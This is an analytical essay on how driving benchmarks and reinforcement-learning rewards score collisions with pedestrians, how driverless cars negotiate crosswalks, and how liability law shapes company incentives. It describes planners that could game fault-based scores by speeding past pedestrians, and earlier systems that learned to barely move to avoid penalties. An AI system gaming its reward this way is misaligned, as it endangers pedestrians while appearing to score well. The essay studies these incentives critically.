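To decide who is at fault, the software looks at the geometry of the contact. The documentation of Autoware, an open-source driving system, sets out its version of the test in *EPDMS Metrics*:

1. If the car is stopped (moving at no more than 0.05 metres per second), it is not at fault.
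2. Otherwise, if the other party is standing still, the car is at fault.
3. Otherwise, if the other party is behind the car, the car is not at fault.
4. Otherwise, if the car's front bumper touches the other party, the car is at fault.
5. Any remaining contact is with the car's side. The car is at fault only if it was straddling lanes or had left the drivable area.

nuReasoning sorts contacts in much the same way.

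### Three contacts with a pedestrian

If the front bumper of a moving car hits a woman who is crossing the road, the car is at fault and scores zero for the scene, regardless of whether she was in a crosswalk, how suddenly she stepped out or what colour the signal was. So the at-fault score, despite its name, does not encode jaywalking in this case. It is stricter than RSS, under which a car can be "not responsible" for hitting someone who steps out too late.

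The choice of test scenes may make the crosswalk matter again. Motional graded planners in its 2023 competition on 14 types of scene. Only one type's description mentions a pedestrian, and that pedestrian is crossing at a crosswalk. People may cross mid-block in the other scenes, but no separate score would show that a planner handled them badly. Even the crosswalk scenes were hard for planners. When other road users followed their recorded paths, the simple rule-based planner that Karnchanachari and colleagues tested scored 0.30 on those scenes, compared with 0.73 overall.

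If the car is moving along its lane and the woman walks into its side, the collision score doesn't change. The score treats the lane as the car's, much as Washington's 1913 regulations did. The same would be true at a marked crosswalk in the middle of a block, where the law requires the car to yield to her. The score gives her less protection there than traffic law does.

A small difference in timing can decide the score. At 30 mph, a car 4.5 metres long passes a point in about a third of a second. If the woman reaches the car's path just before the car does, the bumper hits her and the car scores zero. If she reaches it a tenth of a second after the bumper has passed, she walks into the door and the car gets full marks for avoiding collisions, although it cut her off in both cases. In principle, a planner trained on this score could learn to speed up so that its bumper got past her.

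Some versions of the test are stricter. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) also counts side contacts against the car when it is in an intersection. The same contact can then score zero there but carry no penalty mid-block, which is the closest these collision scores come to the law on jaywalking. In Autoware's version, the time-to-collision term can also deduct points if the woman was almost directly ahead.

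Finally, suppose she walks into a stopped car. The car receives no penalty, which seems right if it is waiting at a light and she brushes against it. But the test uses the car's speed only at the moment of contact, so a car that pulled across a crosswalk and stopped right in front of her would also receive no penalty.

### What the score leaves out

The collision score does not depend on how hard the car hits. A frontal collision with a pedestrian scores zero whether the car is travelling at 5 km/h or 50 km/h, so a planner that can no longer avoid one cannot improve this score by braking. By contrast, nuTonomy's energy rule would favour every reduction in speed.

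The collision score also does not reward a car for slowing down near someone who might step out but doesn't. Other parts of the score can penalise slowing down. In nuReasoning, half of the quality score depends on how close the car is, after five seconds, to where the human driver was. Suppose the human drove past a waiting woman at a steady 30 mph, and a planner averaged 27 mph as a precaution. The planner's car would finish 6.7 metres behind, and its total score would fall from 1 to about 0.5. In NAVSIM, the same loss of progress would lower the score by only about 4 points out of 100.

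The nuReasoning example is extreme, and the benchmark probably contains few scenes like it. Huang and colleagues kept only scenes in which something unusual made the human driver brake, yield or otherwise change course, and copying the human in those scenes often means being careful. But this selection also excludes most of the people whom human drivers passed without slowing, so the benchmark can't show much about whether a planner would treat those people better.

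### Road users who cannot react

The benchmarks' designers had a practical reason to filter collisions by fault. NAVSIM replays the recorded movements of everyone around the car, which stay the same even if the planner drives differently from the human. If the planner brakes where the human kept going, the recorded car behind may hit the planner's car.

Replay can also cause false collisions with pedestrians. Suppose a man crossed just after the human driver had passed. A car with a more cautious planner may still be in his way when he sets off, and he will follow his recorded path into the side of it. A real person would probably have waited or gone around. Without the filter, the planner would lose points for driving more cautiously than the human.

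*CaRL* (2025) trained planners by trial and error in nuPlan. Its training software ignored contacts while the car was stationary, because some collisions with replayed road users were unavoidable. In one reported failure, the car hit pedestrians who could not react and veered off the road while trying to avoid them.

The filter is crude because the geometry of a contact does not indicate whether replay caused it. The same side contact can occur when a person walks into the car only because a recording can't react, or when the car cuts that person off.

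Simulated road users that react would remove part of the problem. nuPlan offers vehicles that follow simple rules for keeping their distance, but it still replays pedestrians and cyclists because, according to Karnchanachari and colleagues, their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". That is a fair description, but a planner most needs to practise with people who don't cooperate with traffic.

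*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-following vehicles with more realistic ones that had learned from recorded traffic. It kept nuPlan's original score and added two measures. Some filtering still makes sense in such a simulation, since a planner shouldn't lose points when another car hits it from behind. But there is less reason to ignore a pedestrian who walks into the car's side as simulated pedestrians become able to stop. Meanwhile, researchers could report how many pedestrian contacts the filter removed and look at those scenes individually, since the software already detects each contact before it assigns fault.

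The second version of NAVSIM also generally gives a planner full marks on a measure if the human driver scored zero on it, as *PlanWAM* explains. Dauner and colleagues had found that low human scores often came from errors in the data, such as a misplaced outline of another vehicle, so the rule prevents unfair penalties. But it also makes the human driver the standard of care. If the human came within 0.9 seconds of hitting a pedestrian, a planner that does the same may lose no points.

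### Rewards that penalise every collision

A benchmark scores a finished planner, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning shapes how the planner learns to drive. Several recent research systems use rewards that penalize collisions regardless of fault. In *RAD* (2025), any overlap between the car and another road user or obstacle brings a penalty and ends the practice run. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road.

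Penalising collisions alone does not produce a useful car. *DriveMind* (2025) describes earlier systems whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They learned to drive at almost zero speed, since a car that barely moves rarely hits anything. Designers therefore add a reward for progress, which means deciding how much danger to accept to save a given amount of time.

The reward in *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) shows how much this can matter. A run without a collision earns the share of the route that the car completed, and a run with a collision earns −1. Suppose that, in a short run, driving at normal speed completes the whole route, while slowing down for a person at the kerb completes 95% of it and removes any risk of hitting her. If p is the chance of hitting her at normal speed, keeping that speed earns 1 − 2p on average, and slowing earns 0.95. Slowing pays only if p is above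 2.5%, or one in forty. No sensible driver would accept a one-in-forty chance of hitting someone to save that little time, yet the reward makes no allowance for blame at all. (*CorrectionPlanner* also penalises the planner for straying too far from a version trained on human driving, which may make it more careful than the reward alone would.)

Larger penalties can reduce crashes. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) compares versions of a planner with different penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. With both penalties at 0.1, the planner crashed in 4.4% of its runs and succeeded in 95.6%. With both at 3.0, it had no crashes and succeeded in 99.8%. The larger penalties did not make the planner too cautious to finish its routes, though success rates don't measure how much they slowed it down.

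The same work does use fault when it generates dangerous scenes to test planners. The generator receives one reward for a collision that is the tested car's fault and a separate one for a collision that isn't. If developers set the second reward low, the generator will be rewarded less for finding scenes in which a pedestrian makes the mistake, even though a safety team should want to see them.

### What companies have disclosed

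These rewards come from research systems, and it is hard to know what the driverless cars now on the road optimise. nuTonomy published the form of its objective in 2019 but not its production rules. Motional's public benchmarks show how its researchers chose to grade planners, but they are only weak evidence of how the company trains its taxis. Waymo has described its Critic publicly without saying how it weighs safety against progress and comfort, or whether a collision counts for less when someone else caused it.

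The difference could matter a good deal to pedestrians. Police reports and insurance claims also sort crashes by blame, so they might not reveal a problem that a company's own scoring had missed. A regulator could start by asking for the penalty for hitting a pedestrian who is at fault and the penalty for a second of delay.

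## Yielding: who gives way when the car never tires of waiting

The penalty a planner assigns to delay also affects people the car is in no danger of hitting. With a small penalty, the car can wait at a crosswalk for as long as people keep coming, but a larger one will make it look for a chance to go first.

A legal duty to yield does not guarantee that drivers will, and a willing driver may be too close to stop. In Illinois, a driver who passes a woman waiting at the kerb has probably broken no rule, even if he could easily have stopped for her. A car that brakes for everyone yields to a man crossing mid-block even where the law tells him to wait, but it can still hit him if he steps out too close to it.

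### The crosswalk game

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball used a simple game to predict what happens when pedestrians meet cars that always stop. Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compared a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a driver would each like to go first, but both would much rather wait than collide.

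The table illustrates the game with invented numbers, which express every outcome as seconds lost.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 10 | Pedestrian loses 10 million, car loses 1 million |
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 10 | Pedestrian loses 10, car loses 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. In both, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Local habit helps decide which one occurs. Where pedestrians normally wait, crossing is riskier and waiting makes even more sense, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Right of way matters in this game only if it changes what drivers do or what pedestrians expect them to do.

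Millard-Ball argued that on most streets pedestrians defer to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. With the numbers above, crossing makes sense only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million, and few people could be that sure a driver they don't know will stop.

If a driverless car reliably brakes for people and has room to stop, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. The pedestrian then loses nothing by crossing and 10 seconds by waiting, so she crosses. She can do the same mid-block, so the car's braking gives her priority even where the law may require her to wait.

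The prediction holds only if pedestrians can recognise driverless cars or few human drivers are left on the road, as Millard-Ball conceded, according to TransportXtra. The cars must also be going slowly enough, and be visible from far enough away, to stop in time.

Millard-Ball described three possible futures for cities. In the first, pedestrians take over the streets, with children playing basketball on residential roads, driverless cars crawling through city centres, and many travellers walking or cycling instead. In the second, governments keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and ticketing jaywalkers. According to Scientific American, pedestrians who broke the law in this future would also bear most of the liability for collisions. In the third, people keep driving themselves because human drivers can still make pedestrians wait, and so get through town faster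 than driverless cars.

Millard-Ball thought that perhaps none of these would fully prevail, and that law and street design would shape the result as much as technology. He also saw an opportunity for shared streets that give pedestrians legal priority, which would be more feasible if most cars were driverless.

### Would people really step out?

Survey evidence gives the prediction some support. *Wait or cross?*, a 2026 paper on pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises Zhao and colleagues' survey of 493 people in Australia. In risky situations, respondents were more willing to cross in front of a driverless car than in front of a human-driven one, and thought doing so was less dangerous.

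Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023) surveyed 1,003 people in the Philadelphia and Seattle areas for *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*. They told respondents that driverless cars stop automatically for pedestrians. About half still said they would feel less safe on foot with such cars around, and about 14% said they would feel safer.

Each respondent also made 12 choices between crossing mid-block and walking to a signalised intersection. Guerra and colleagues randomly assigned people to imagine streets where none, half or all of the cars were driverless. When no cars were driverless, the odds of choosing to cross mid-block were about 5 times as high for people who jaywalked more than eight times a week as for people who jaywalked less than three times a week. When all cars were driverless, they were about 10 times as high. This fits the idea that driverless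 cars would embolden people who already take risks, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the increase could be due to chance.

Darkness cut the odds of jaywalking by 52% when all the cars were driverless and by 37% when none were, although a car with lidar does not depend on daylight. Guerra and colleagues concluded that major changes in how pedestrians behave around cars might be unlikely. Survey answers are weak evidence either way, since people who have watched many driverless taxis stop may feel differently from those who have only read that they do.

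### Cars that do not always stop

Some researchers want to solve the problem by making the car less predictable. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, argued that a car that always yields can get stuck as one pedestrian after another walks in front of it. Their software treats an encounter as a series of quick rounds in which the car and the pedestrian each choose to go fast or slow. The chance of yielding rises as they approach each other, but there is always some chance, perhaps a very small one, that the car won't yield, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let it go first.

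Soni and Fox tested the software on 27 people, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and slowed the pedestrians too by having them take small steps. A passenger held a switch that stopped the vehicle when released. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to collide.

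The model fitted best if pedestrians treated a collision as only about as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would have expected the equivalent delay in real traffic to be millions of seconds. One explanation is that people trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. This supports Millard-Ball's point that people act more aggressively when they are sure a vehicle will stop, but the evidence comes from only three incidents.

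A threat of collision works only if the car would sometimes carry it out, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of care. Soni and Fox suggest that a car could instead rely on a milder penalty, the discomfort of a vehicle coming very close. This might work on a healthy adult who understands what the car is doing. A small child might not notice the threat, and an older person might fall while trying to get out of the way.

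In the model, a stronger player facing a weaker one yields less often, so it wins more often. Software built on this model would give the car an advantage because the car can do more damage. Norton described motorists having the same advantage in the 1920s, when the danger of cars helped them claim the road.

In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*, Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2023) tested less accommodating cars in virtual reality. They asked 50 people to cross a four-lane road to collect food from a restaurant, with the nearest crosswalk too far away to be practical. The participants completed 1,331 usable crossings on three road designs: undivided, with a central turning lane, and with a raised median.

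The simulated cars drove at up to 20 mph and kept their speed if a person stayed at the kerb. If the person walked into a car's path, the car slowed down and yielded. Zou and colleagues compared three versions:

- The cars had no signal lights.
- The cars showed a yellow light to people at the kerb, meaning that they were willing to negotiate. A red light warned that a car was too close to stop.
- Groups of cars with blue lights, which would not stop for anyone, joined the cars with yellow lights.

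On average, people took 21.8 seconds to cross, including 6.1 seconds waiting at the kerb and 4.3 in the middle of the road. The yellow light cut the total by 3.3 seconds compared with no light, because people stepped out sooner. Adding the blue cars made crossings 3.8 seconds longer than with yellow lights alone, which brought the total back to about what it was with no lights.

Zou and colleagues concluded that cars that do not stop could produce "a more controlled crossing". People waited longer for such cars, but the study measured waiting and walking times, not safety. The researchers taught every participant what the lights meant and continued only with those who understood. Two-thirds of the participants were under 30. The four people aged 60 or over took about 7 seconds longer to cross than those under 30, so a street designed around the typical participant might suit older people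 badly.

The blue light on the front of the car would show pedestrians who has priority. This would help somewhat, because people can plan more easily when they know the car won't yield than when they have to guess. But a real car would still have to brake for someone who misunderstood the light, and once pedestrians learned this, the light would deter them less.

### Asking pedestrians to change

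Others have proposed changing how pedestrians behave. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund invested in driverless-car companies, told Bloomberg in 2018, a few months after the Tempe crash, "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate.'" Supporters argued that driverless cars could reach the streets sooner if pedestrians used crosswalks, where markings and signals help software identify them. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* reported these remarks and strongly objected.

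The Governors Highway Safety Association, in a report sponsored by the insurer State Farm, said that "new public outreach or even enforcement efforts" might be needed. CNN Tech raised the possibility of fitting cars with facial recognition to identify people who deliberately blocked them, but acknowledged that this would create other problems.

Streetsblog replied that engineers should adapt the cars to people rather than ask people to adapt to the cars. It pointed out that unpainted crosswalks are also legal, so a person can follow Ng's advice to be lawful and still cross where there are none of the visual clues the software relies on. It compared the proposals to the early jaywalking laws, which it said car companies had promoted to shift blame onto the people their cars were killing.

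The comparison is partly right. As in the 1920s, people with money in a new kind of vehicle asked pedestrians to change their habits so that the vehicle could spread. But Ng's request was not a national publicity campaign, and since then several cities and states have relaxed or repealed their jaywalking laws. A driverless-car company can also change how its whole fleet behaves, which motordom could not do with the drivers of Los Angeles in 1924.

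Asking pedestrians to use crosswalks is not unreasonable, since it might prevent some injuries while the technology improves. It becomes a problem if companies use it as a reason not to make their cars safe around people who ignore the request, and young children are among the least likely to comply.

Pedestrians would prefer to restrict the cars. When Guerra and colleagues asked respondents to choose among five policies, slightly over a third wanted to disable self-driving functions in areas with many pedestrians, and another quarter wanted to limit driverless cars to 30 mph on urban streets. About 16% chose fences or other barriers, and less than 15% chose stricter jaywalking enforcement. Guerra and colleagues recommended that cities build more mid-block crossings so that people can cross safely and legally near where they already want to.

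### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo's early cars behaved much as Millard-Ball expected. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, called them "deferential" in an interview published by WUKY (2025). If a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would always let the other car go first. Bindley said that some of the cars now drive more like humans, and that a Waymo arriving first at the stop will go first.

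The change also affects crosswalks. SFist (2025), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, said that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. It described this as something most human drivers do, "even if it is technically against the rules".

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", according to Futurism. He said their earlier, more passive driving had disrupted traffic and called the change "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", MotorBiscuit reported.

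Waymo has made its cars drive more assertively without, as far as anyone has shown, giving up the ability to stop. Millard-Ball's three futures did not include this outcome. He was right that a car that yields very readily would be at a disadvantage in city traffic, but he assumed that it would keep driving that way. A car that rolls toward someone who has almost reached the kerb can still brake if she turns back, but it may also make her hurry, much as Soni and Fox's milder threat would.

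Being as cautious as possible can cause crashes, because a car that stops unexpectedly may be hit from behind. Millard-Ball noted that most collisions involving Google's early cars happened when human drivers hit them from behind. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that police cited the driver for following too closely. A Waymo that brakes earlier and more gently would give the driver behind more warning, so yielding to pedestrians need not conflict with avoiding rear-end crashes.

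A car can also avoid hitting a pedestrian without yielding to her, which leaves less room for error. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi accelerated from 5.5 mph to about 13.5 mph while a woman was in the crosswalk ahead of it, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The taxi did not hit her then, but a human driver in the next lane, who had also accelerated, hit her and knocked her into the taxi's path, and the taxi ran over her. If the taxi had waited for her to finish crossing, it would have been further back and moving more slowly.

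School buses are a simpler test, because drivers must stop for a bus with its stop sign out whether or not a child is crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. In December 2025, Waymo said it would file a voluntary software recall to improve how its cars slow and stop around buses, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

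### Complaints, and a toddler in a crosswalk

In 2026, CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos that described hundreds of incidents involving Waymo's cars. Some were alleged failures to yield to pedestrians, and others involved construction zones, emergency vehicles and flooded streets. Maxwell (2026) writes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that San Francisco residents reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

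Neither figure shows how often the cars yield. Complaints miss people who waited at the kerb while a taxi went by and didn't think it worth reporting, and many rides never involve a waiting pedestrian. A useful rate would be the share of times the car yielded when someone was waiting or starting to cross. Near-miss reports would also help, but an Arizona bill that would have required companies to file them failed to advance.

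Crash figures also don't measure how often a car yields when it should. Waymo estimates that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. A car could achieve that by braking well at the last moment and still make people wait more often than it should.

On Friday 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. Fisher said a Waymo, which had been waiting at a stop sign, began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He ran forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he said (Maxwell 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*).

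Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Fisher said the car seemed to have detected them and had displayed a signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

Both accounts could be mostly true. The car may have started forward, detected the fall and stopped before Fisher reached the spot. Its recordings could probably show the order of events. But even if Waymo is right, the car did not yield in a way that Fisher could rely on. A parent has a second or two to decide whether a moving car is about to stop, and cannot see what it is programmed to do next. The car would have avoided this problem by staying at the stop sign until the family had left the crosswalk.

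### Learning from drivers who do not yield

Human drivers are not a high standard for yielding, and they make some pedestrians wait longer than others. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, by Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins (2015), describes an experiment in downtown Portland, Oregon. Three Black men and three white men, all with the same legal right of way, took turns trying to cross at a marked crosswalk while observers counted the cars that went by. Over 88 crossings, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

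Software that learns from human driving could copy such habits. Suppose a developer has 100 recordings of pedestrians who have just stepped into a crosswalk, and the driver stops in only 40 of them. A neural network trained to reproduce how often drivers stop will stop about 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common action will never stop in this situation. Both networks have learned a local custom that may be worse for pedestrians than the law, though neither contains a rule that cars go first.

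A car trained on recordings from a city where drivers usually stop would yield more often, and might seem oddly polite elsewhere. A network that processes camera images could also learn to treat people differently by race if the drivers in its training data did so and skin colour was visible. This still needs to be tested, since no company appears to have published a version of the Portland experiment for its own cars. A car that yielded equally to everyone would be an improvement on the drivers Goddard and colleagues observed.

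Developers can add rules to correct what a network learns. A legal check on each trajectory, like Waymo's, could make the car stop for a person who has stepped into the crosswalk. It would do less for someone still at the kerb, where the car may do what drivers usually do or what its designers decide is assertive enough.

Once there are many driverless cars, they can also change the custom. Both outcomes of the crosswalk game are stable, so a large fleet whose cars all behave the same way could push a city toward either one. More people will step out if they find that the taxis stop, and more will wait if the taxis keep going. If more people wait, the cars' recordings will show that people rarely step into the road at the crosswalk, and a planner that learns from those recordings will have even less reason to slow down.

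## Reasonable care: who pays when a driverless car hits a pedestrian

A car that drives more assertively saves its operator a little time on every trip but is slightly more likely to hit someone. How much the operator would pay for a collision depends partly on how the law divides blame. If a court would put most of the blame on the pedestrian, the operator may pay little or nothing, so it has less financial reason to make its cars slow down near people who might step into the street.

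### Negligence and product liability

An injured pedestrian in the United States can usually bring two kinds of claim. One is negligence, for which she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) write in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, a British handbook, that the duty is rarely disputed, since courts have long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users.

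Most of the argument is therefore about whether the driving was careful. If a person was driving, jurors can imagine themselves in that person's place. If nobody was, the pedestrian has to show that a company was careless, for example by sending the car onto a street it couldn't handle, or by releasing software that had driven too fast past people at the kerb in the company's own simulations.

A product liability claim concerns a defect in the car or its software, so in principle the woman at the kerb doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. But American courts usually judge a design by weighing its dangers against its benefits, and many expect the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative was available. She might have to prove that different software would have slowed the taxi in time without causing more crashes elsewhere. Her lawyers would need the car's recordings,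 a way to test the software, and expensive experts, which would be hard to justify for a broken wrist. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, argued in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that negligence suits everyday crashes far better, and that product liability should keep its usual, narrower role.

The company's lawyers will also examine what the pedestrian did. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness without debate over whether the conduct was sensible. The doctrine applies both to a driver who runs a red light and to a pedestrian who fails to yield mid-block, if the violation helped cause the injury and the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. In California, the violation creates a presumption of carelessness, which the pedestrian can try to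 rebut. The Freedom to Walk Act restricted police stops but kept the duty to yield, so a company can still use that duty against her in court.

Courts make allowances for children. A California jury compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, and a child under five cannot be negligent.

Some cases don't fit the crossing rules neatly. According to Streetsblog, the Governors Highway Safety Association imagined a pedestrian who signals to a driverless car that he is about to cross mid-block and gets hit anyway. A human driver who had seen the signal would struggle to claim surprise. If the car's cameras recorded the gesture but its software had not been trained to recognize it, the pedestrian's lawyer could argue that the company should have trained it to do so.

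### A $1 million injury

Suppose a driverless car hits a woman crossing mid-block. Her losses come to $1 million, and a jury finds her 60% to blame and the company 40%. The amount she receives depends on the state's law.

Under pure comparative fault, which California, New York and Arizona use, the court subtracts her share of the fault and awards her $400,000. Texas and Illinois also reduce damages by the injured person's share, but under their "51% bar" anyone more than half to blame recovers nothing, so she gets nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still have contributory negligence, under which any carelessness by the injured person that contributed to the injury normally defeats the claim.

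| Pedestrian's share of blame | Pure comparative fault | 51% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

No formula produces these percentages, so they are less exact than they look. In *Jackson v Murray*, a Scottish case, a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus in front of a car doing about 50 mph. The driver had seen the minibus but had not slowed down. The trial judge put 90% of the blame on the girl, an appeal court put 70% on her, and in 2015 a divided UK Supreme Court settled on 50%. For a $1 million injury, she would have received $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 depending on the court, and in Texas she would have received nothing under the first two splits.

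A 51% bar makes this uncertainty more expensive for the pedestrian. If damages are $1 million and the company's lawyers persuade the jury to raise the pedestrian's share of the fault from 50% to 51%, the pedestrian recovers nothing and the company saves $500,000. The lawyers also start with an advantage, because the company owns the recordings and employs the people who understand them.

Those recordings can also help the pedestrian. States with contributory negligence often make an exception when the driver had the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash. It was once hard to prove what a driver had seen and when, but a driverless car's log might show that the car had tracked her for three seconds and could have stopped within two.

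### Countries that protect people on foot

France, the Netherlands and Germany base liability on the danger that motor vehicles create. All three hold somebody on the vehicle's side liable without proof of careless driving, and all three require vehicles to be insured. These rules work much the same way whether or not there is a human driver. The countries differ a good deal in how far a pedestrian's own mistakes can reduce the payment.

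France's *Loi Badinter*, passed in 1985, goes furthest. An injured pedestrian receives full compensation for bodily harm unless her own "inexcusable" fault was the sole cause of the accident. France's highest civil court defines this as a deliberate and exceptionally serious fault that exposes her, for no good reason, to a danger she should have recognised. Crossing carelessly in the middle of a block normally falls well short of that, so the woman in the example would receive the full $1 million. People under 16, over 70 or with a severe disability are compensated even after an inexcusable fault, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

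In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable to an injured pedestrian or cyclist unless the crash was beyond the driver's control, a defence that courts rarely accept. A pedestrian aged 14 or over normally receives at least half of her losses however careless she was, so the woman would get at least $500,000. A child under 14 receives full compensation. Neither guarantee applies if the injured person acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent.

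German law makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable, except for events such as natural disasters, but allows courts to reduce damages for the injured person's carelessness. The woman might therefore receive the same $400,000 as in California, but a court that thought her grossly careless could award nothing. Courts cannot reduce damages for a child under 10 who makes an unintentional mistake in traffic. German law caps the keeper's strict liability at €10 million for crashes caused by automated driving, twice the usual amount.

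Strict liability alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a pedestrian will be paid in full. Under the German rule, she doesn't have to prove that the software drove carelessly, but only the French and Dutch rules limit how much her crossing can reduce her compensation.

These countries chose their rules mainly to compensate injured people. The rules probably change how people drive less than one might expect, because insurers pay the claims and drivers pay only somewhat higher premiums. A company with thousands of driverless taxis, by contrast, pays for all its crashes, either directly or through premiums based on its record, and it can change how every car drives with one software update.

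### The legal outcome in Tempe

The Tempe crash could have produced an American ruling on how much care the law requires of driving software. Under Arizona's pure comparative fault rule, Elaine Herzberg's crossing would have reduced her family's damages without ending their claim. But Uber settled with her husband and daughter on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after she died.

A prosecutor announced in 2019 that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

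No court decided whether it was careless to build a system that discarded Herzberg's tracking history, or to leave one person to supervise it. BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* contrasts the American readiness to blame backup drivers with Britain's rules, and favors the British approach. A driverless taxi has no operator to prosecute, so responsibility for a similar crash today would mostly fall on either the company or the pedestrian.

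### What slowing down is worth to the company

A calculation shows how these rules affect a developer. Suppose that slowing down on one block adds three seconds to a trip, costs the company 3 cents of taxi time, and prevents one $1 million injury in every 20 million trips. Slowing down then avoids an average of 5 cents in injury costs per trip, which is more than the 3 cents it costs. Suppose also that a jury would find the company careless for not slowing down, but would put 60% of the blame on the pedestrian.

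| Rule | Damages saved per trip by slowing | Worth 3 cents to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays in full | 5 cents | Yes |
| Pure comparative fault | 2 cents | No |
| 51% bar or contributory negligence | 0 cents | No |

The numbers are invented. Under pure comparative fault, slowing would still save money on a more dangerous street, for example if the injury happened once in every 5 million trips. Under a 51% bar, slowing would not save money however dangerous the street was, as long as juries kept putting most of the blame on pedestrians.

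Real incentives are less stark, because the company doesn't know in advance who will step into the street. Some will be small children, whom juries rarely blame, and some will have the right of way. A car that slows down for everyone also avoids those claims. But a planner that can distinguish adults from children, and crosswalks from the middle of a block, could make the car drive cautiously only where a collision would be expensive for the company.

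The prospect of a smaller award probably adds very little to pedestrians' caution, because stepping in front of a car already risks their lives and few people know their state's rule on comparative fault. The usual defence of reducing damages, that pedestrians should also have a reason to be careful, is therefore fair only up to a point. A company's lawyers and engineers, by contrast, can read the rule and plan around it.

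Damages also depend on who is injured, because they include lost earnings. A crash that disables a retired woman generally costs the company less than one that disables a surgeon, although both pedestrians need the same room to cross the road.

A company can lose far more than any of these amounts when officials or customers stop trusting it. If each of the 2,895 Waymo cars in one current federal inquiry earned $200 a day (again, an invented figure), a day off the road would cost Waymo about $580,000, more than the woman would recover in California. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the October 2023 crash, partly because the state said the company had not been open about video of the taxi dragging the woman. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the expense and growing competition.

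Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt or claims damages. When Austin's school district reported Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped running at school times, as requested, and whether it planned a recall. The recall that followed covered 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB. NHTSA (2026) recorded that in June 2026 Waymo also recalled 3,871 driving systems that might enter closed freeway construction zones.

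The school-bus recall may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said it had updated every car (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

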